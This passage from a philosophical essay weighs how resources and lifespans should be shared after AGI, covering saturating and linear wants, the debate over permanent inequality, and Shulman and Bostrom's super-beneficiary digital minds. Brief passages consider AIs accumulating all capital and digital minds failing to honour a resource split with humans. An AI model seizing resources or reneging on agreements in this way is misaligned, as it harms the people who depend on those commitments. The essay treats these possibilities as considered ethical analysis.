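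Under sufficiency, how much Beth should give up depends almost entirely on the threshold. If 10,000 years is enough, she should give up 9,000 of her years, less than 1% of what she has, but if 1,000 years is enough, she has no reason to give up any.

### Whether Ann has a complaint

Ann may have grounds for complaint even though she will live longer than anyone in history, because she gets 1,000 years and Beth gets a million. The ratio between their lives is about the same as that between an infant who dies at 33 days and someone who dies at 90. The comparison exaggerates Ann's misfortune in one way, since the infant never gets to do anything and Ann has time for about eleven ordinary lifetimes. But Ann misses 999,000 good years, far more than the 90 the infant misses.

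Beth would lose as much from a transfer as Ann would gain, so Ann can't make the usual complaint against the rich, that they keep things they barely use. Her complaint has to be about fairness, and its strength depends on how Beth got her fortune. It is strong if Beth merely inherited shares in the right company. It is even stronger if the supply of computing is fixed, because Beth's purchases then raise the price that Ann pays.

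The complaint also depends on how much Ann now values the distant future. If her concern for herself fades by 10% per century, her 1,000 years are worth 651 years at full value to her now, and Beth's million years would be worth 1,000. By Ann's present standards, she has about a third less than Beth, although her life is 99.9% shorter. She may feel differently in her 999th year, when she still wants to go on living but, unlike Beth, has little time left.

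### Alexander's moon

L Rudolf L argues that AI would entrench whoever already holds capital. This worry has become common in Silicon Valley, where people joke about having only a few years left to escape a "permanent underclass". In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander tells them to stop worrying. He argues that if AI doesn't destroy everyone, his readers would be comfortable even if a few very rich people took over, because some of the rich would be generous. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander says the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He thinks it would be a waste to spend the most important years in history trying to get a moon that is 20% bigger.

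After many readers objected, Alexander restated the argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse, and only one assumes that wants saturate.

One claim is that almost everyone will stay at least as well off as today. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings would need to receive 1% of wealth through charity or government to stay as well off, or 0.0001% if the economy grows a millionfold. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. The claim doesn't depend on wants saturating, but it does depend on some charity or taxes continuing.

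A commenter who sides with L Rudolf L doubts that generosity toward distant strangers will last, because it depends on cultural forces that superintelligent AI might change. If the rich have linear wants, giving also requires a greater sacrifice from them. An owner who has run out of selfish uses for money can give away 10% without noticing, but one who would use all her money to buy more years of life loses a tenth of those years. Alexander's minimum would still require little sacrifice, because an owner who could buy a million years would lose only one year by giving away 0.0001%.

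L Rudolf L doesn't dispute that great wealth could end poverty. He calculated that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1% of their wealth could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. He worries more that states will stop caring about people whose work they no longer need, and that nobody without capital will be able to change anything. Alexander agrees that coups and rule by a few oligarchs are serious dangers, but thinks they are reasons to defend democracy rather than to get rich.

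Alexander's other claim is that raising one's fortune from six digits to eight before the transition would buy little more than pride. This does assume saturation. The table shows how many times as good the richer person's life would be on each of the shapes used earlier, if the poorer person has 1,000 units:

| Difference in wealth | Bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more | 1.0002 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
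| 100 times as much | 1.001 | 1.67 | 100 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.001 | 2 | 1,000 |

He is right about the bigger moon if utility is bounded, and nearly right if it is logarithmic. If utility is linear, someone whose moon would keep her alive for a million years could have 200,000 more, each worth as much as the years before it. Even if utility is logarithmic, going from six digits to eight is worth a great deal.

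*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander's earlier reply to L Rudolf L, lists eight reasons to doubt that inequality will become permanent, two of which depend on saturation. There may be nothing left to buy except prestige goods such as ancient artefacts, or a basic income may pay for enough computing to customise a virtual world however one likes. Neither reason accounts for the cost of living in that world for longer. Another of his reasons is a wealth tax, which he thinks quite likely once voters face the prospect of immortal plutocrats.

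He also expects large gaps between generations. If investments grew 1,000-fold in a year and everyone received $50,000, someone who invested half would have $25 million a year later. People born after the boom would never catch up. This may hardly matter if people spend their money on comforts, but if they spend it on living longer, those born later would have shorter lives.

*If stars were given out today* also assumes saturation. It divides the stars of the Milky Way according to present wealth, which gives people with less than $10,000 an average of 0.16 stars each and people with more than $1 million an average of 400. If people instead divided all the galaxies they could reach, the poorest group would average about 3% of a Milky Way each. According to the post, it is hard to imagine anyone wanting more. The extra galaxies would help people with bounded wants, but a millionaire would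 still have about 2,500 times as many stars as someone in the poorest group.

### Lifespans rather than mansions

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the transition goes well. In its epilogue, people can sell their claims to space, and those who were rich before AGI end up with much of it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that "the stakes are lifespans, not mansions". A thousand galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, so the owner of one galaxy would die roughly 1,000 times sooner than the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived. This objection is Ann's complaint on a larger scale, and the complaint fails if either person's wants saturate before her galaxy runs out.

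The post proposes giving everyone a share of space that they can't sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years. It compares these restrictions with bans on selling organs, and warns that when Russians received shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed, most sold them cheaply and a few people soon controlled the companies.

The case for such a ban depends on why people would sell. It would harm owners who had run out of uses for a galaxy, and it would make little difference to those who wanted more years of life and understood what a galaxy could provide, since they would rarely sell anyway. The ban would mainly help people who would otherwise sell before they understood this. That probably includes most people alive when AGI arrives, because they will never have thought seriously about living for a million years. A long waiting period might protect them almost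 as well. Wide ownership might also help fund shared aims, as in the example of a million galaxy owners.

The post's other idea is to allocate space within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a future contest or civic process. One reader replied that people would clone themselves to win. The author answered that the rules could count all of a person's clones as one entrant.

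*Plan A* may offer more protection than this dispute suggests. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's summary, everyone receives a dividend tied to computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. An income tied to computing is close to an income in subjective years, so it would guarantee digital minds a minimum amount of life even if other people's demand raised the price of computing. It would not stop inequality above that minimum from growing.

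### Whether the gap would keep growing

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to rise without strong redistribution, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past. When the rich accumulate more capital, such as hammers, than workers can use, the capital loses value and labor becomes more valuable, which benefits workers. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality because machines could do the work instead. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes and disputes this claim.

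Their forecast is about who will own what, so it doesn't depend on whether wants saturate, but the case for the tax does. If wants are bounded, the tax takes almost nothing the richest owners would miss, and the poor may gain little once they are comfortable, so its main benefit may be to spread power. If wants are linear, the tax could add centuries to many lives, but it would take as many years in total from others. We would then need something like the priority view to justify it, and should expect much stronger resistance.

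*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the whole dispute, arguing that it shows a lack of imagination to expect property rights to survive and let people exchange AI shares for galaxies. *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Trammell and Patel, raises a similar doubt and adds that if AIs could own capital, they would earn the best returns and end up with all of it. The important division would then be between humans and digital minds, rather than between rich and poor humans.

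### Why digital minds may gain more from each unit

Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" that gain so much from what others give up that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could come close to being such creatures, which they call "super-beneficiaries" because the older name is insulting. They list several ways a digital mind might get more well-being than a human from the same resources.

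A year of life can take fewer resources for a digital mind than for a human, because a digital mind needs no food or medical care and virtual goods tend to cost less than physical ones. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

Digital minds could also get more well-being from each year of life than humans do. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance, perhaps with pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst tortures. It would also be something of a coincidence if minds of exactly human size produced the most well-being for the resources they use.

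Some theories equate well-being with getting what one wants. An engineer could build a mind with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars, but it is hard to believe that this mind would have a wonderful life merely because its wish came true. Some philosophers add conditions, such as requiring a person to endorse her desires or feel joy when they are satisfied, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet these too.

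*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, criticises several items on the list. Shulman and Bostrom include the ability to reproduce quickly, but the post objects that a large population of digital minds could produce most of the world's well-being even if none were more efficient than a human. It also argues that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and miss the variety that a good life needs. Finally, the post doubts that one mind's strongest pleasure can be more intense than another's, since we have no agreed way to compare them.

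A reader's reply to the last point is fairly persuasive. Engineers could copy a human brain and change it in small steps, asking the copy after each step whether its pleasures had become stronger. The reader wasn't sure the answers would be reliable, but the procedure at least shows how the comparison could make sense. Not every item on the list has to hold, either. A lower cost per year of life would be enough to make digital minds more efficient, although the post notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for their forecast of costs.

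### What each view would give a super-beneficiary

Suppose a human gets one good year from each unit and a digital mind gets 100, at any scale, and that they have 101 units to divide. Here is what each view recommends:

| View | Units for the human | Human's good years | Digital mind's good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0 | 10,100 |
| Priority, square root | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Priority, logarithm | 50.5 | 50.5 | 5,050 |
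| Equal well-being | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sufficiency, if 50 years is enough | At least 50 | At least 50 | At least 50 |

The priority view is much less favorable to humans here than it was to Ann. With square-root weights, the digital mind's efficiency outweighs its lower priority until it has 10,000 times as much well-being as the human. The human does better only if the weights fall more steeply as well-being rises. Someone who supports the priority view because it protects the worse off may therefore have to choose the weights with this case in mind.

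Digital minds might also be the ones who are worse off. Shulman and Bostrom warn that companies could delete old minds as soon as newer ones did better work on the same hardware. An adult mind that would die after a week, but could live for centuries, has a strong claim to more time. With square-root weights, an extra day for that mind counts about 220 times as much as an extra day for Ann.

Shulman and Bostrom also worry that copying could exhaust an equal basic income, much as it would erode the guaranteed minimum discussed earlier. The Arb Research post replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people extra because they have greater needs, and humans could receive more than digital minds for the same reason. This seems right, but paying according to need only delays the problem. Suppose the budget is a million units, 1,000 humans need 100 each, and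 a digital mind needs one. If everyone received 100, the budget would cover the humans and 9,000 digital minds. If payments matched needs, it would cover the humans and 900,000 digital minds. A digital population that doubled every month would grow from 9,000 to 900,000 in less than seven months.

Some limit on copying therefore seems unavoidable. Shulman and Bostrom argue that we would accept a limit on human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They suggest that anyone who creates a mind might have to post a bond for its upkeep, or that anyone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies.

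### The proposed split

If super-beneficiaries already existed, a strict utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom look for something better by comparing three policies:

| Policy | Value on the total view | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Very low | 100% |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
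| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Perhaps more than 90% |

If neither side knows which will win, both should prefer the compromise to a coin toss between the two extremes. The compromise also protects against moral error, since whoever chooses an extreme might be wrong about what matters.

Most of the argument depends on the 90% figure, and the Arb Research post criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining it. They mention only that digital minds would create astronomical wealth. The post assumes they have diminishing returns in mind, and notes that this is in some tension with Bostrom's own "Astronomical Waste", which suggested that future humans might find new ways to live well that require vast resources. Both papers are tentative, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

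Diminishing returns alone are not enough to support the figure. Suppose that all resources would come to 100 trillion units per human, the number of brain-equivalents in an equal share of the solar system:

| Shape of human benefit | Value to humans of 0.01% | Share that gives humans 90% of the value | Left for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (γ = 2) | Over 99.99% | About 10 units each | Almost everything |
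| Logarithmic | 71% | 4% | 96% |
| Square root | 1% | 81% | 19% |
| Linear | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |

If utility is logarithmic, getting 0.01% of resources would be 90% as good as getting all of them only if there were about 10⁴⁰ units per human. But the bargain still works well with a different split, since giving humans 4% would leave super-beneficiaries 96%. It stops working for utility functions somewhere between the logarithm and the square root. We can't infer from estimates of γ based on present-day spending what people would want once they could buy years.

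### If humans can become digital

Shulman and Bostrom make two points that count against their own figure of 0.01%. They say in a footnote that enhanced or uploaded humans could have some of the advantages of super-beneficiaries. They also note that people who already exist could benefit from running faster. An enhanced or uploaded human might therefore have a use for far more than 0.01%.

The conflict would be milder in one respect if uploaded humans became as efficient as designed minds. Resources would then do as much good in their hands, and a utilitarian would no longer care which group got them. But humans may not catch up completely. Shulman and Bostrom think it could be more expensive to redesign a human mind than to build a happy one from scratch, and that large changes might destroy the person they were meant to help.

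Suppose an uploaded human gets a tenth as much well-being from each unit of resources as a designed super-beneficiary, and both have linear wants. Giving humans everything then achieves 10% of the maximum on the total view and 100% for humans, while giving super-beneficiaries everything achieves 100% and 0%. A coin toss between the two averages 55% on the total view and 50% for humans, and splitting the resources in half gives the same values. With linear wants, no split is better for both sides than a coin toss with the right odds, so the compromise no longer offers the gain that made it attractive.

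People could still have good reasons to share. A fight might destroy many of the resources, and few people would want to settle humanity's future on a coin toss. Someone unsure which moral view is right might also prefer an outcome that no reasonable view condemns. But these reasons don't favour 0.01% in particular. Humans with linear wants would bargain for as much as their power allowed.

At 100 trillion brain-equivalents per person, even a 0.01% share would give everyone now alive 10 billion, enough to run 10,000 minds each at a million times human speed. Each mind would live a million subjective years in one calendar year. If a person's concern for her own future fades by 10% per century, or if she doesn't count copies as more life for herself, the compromise gives her nearly everything she has a self-interested reason to want. On a sufficiency view, it would be acceptable even if her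 wants were linear, unless the threshold were extraordinarily high. So the compromise can still work if humans become digital, but not if they also value every further year or copy equally without limit.

### Keeping the bargain

Humans would also need some assurance that the digital minds would honour the split after outnumbering and outthinking them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will build the same wish into their successors. They compare the human share to the expensive support societies give the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

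One could defend that share by appealing to people's special duties to members of their own community. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this argument because people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. The argument also might not exclude digital minds, since we could have closer ties to the AIs we work with than to human strangers on another continent.

Designing minds to accept a smaller claim per head is also troubling. Many people would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to make the child respect their property. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an embryo has a natural default that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers may have to choose a new mind's preferences. They add that a carefully designed mind might have no hidden desires that the engineered preference would frustrate. Their reply supports the claim that the mind wouldn't suffer better than it supports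 the claim that the mind's consent makes the division fair, since the people who wrote its preferences also benefit from them.

Nicholas Agar concludes, more cautiously, that humans have reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own. One defence of his position is that morality is about making people happy, not creating happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this principle would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The Arb Research post answers that someone can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting the strict version. If Agar is right, and humans can agree not to build such minds, they will never have to decide what share of resources to leave them. But the agreement would have to cover humans who want to turn themselves into super-beneficiaries, and those with linear wants would gain the most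 by breaking it.
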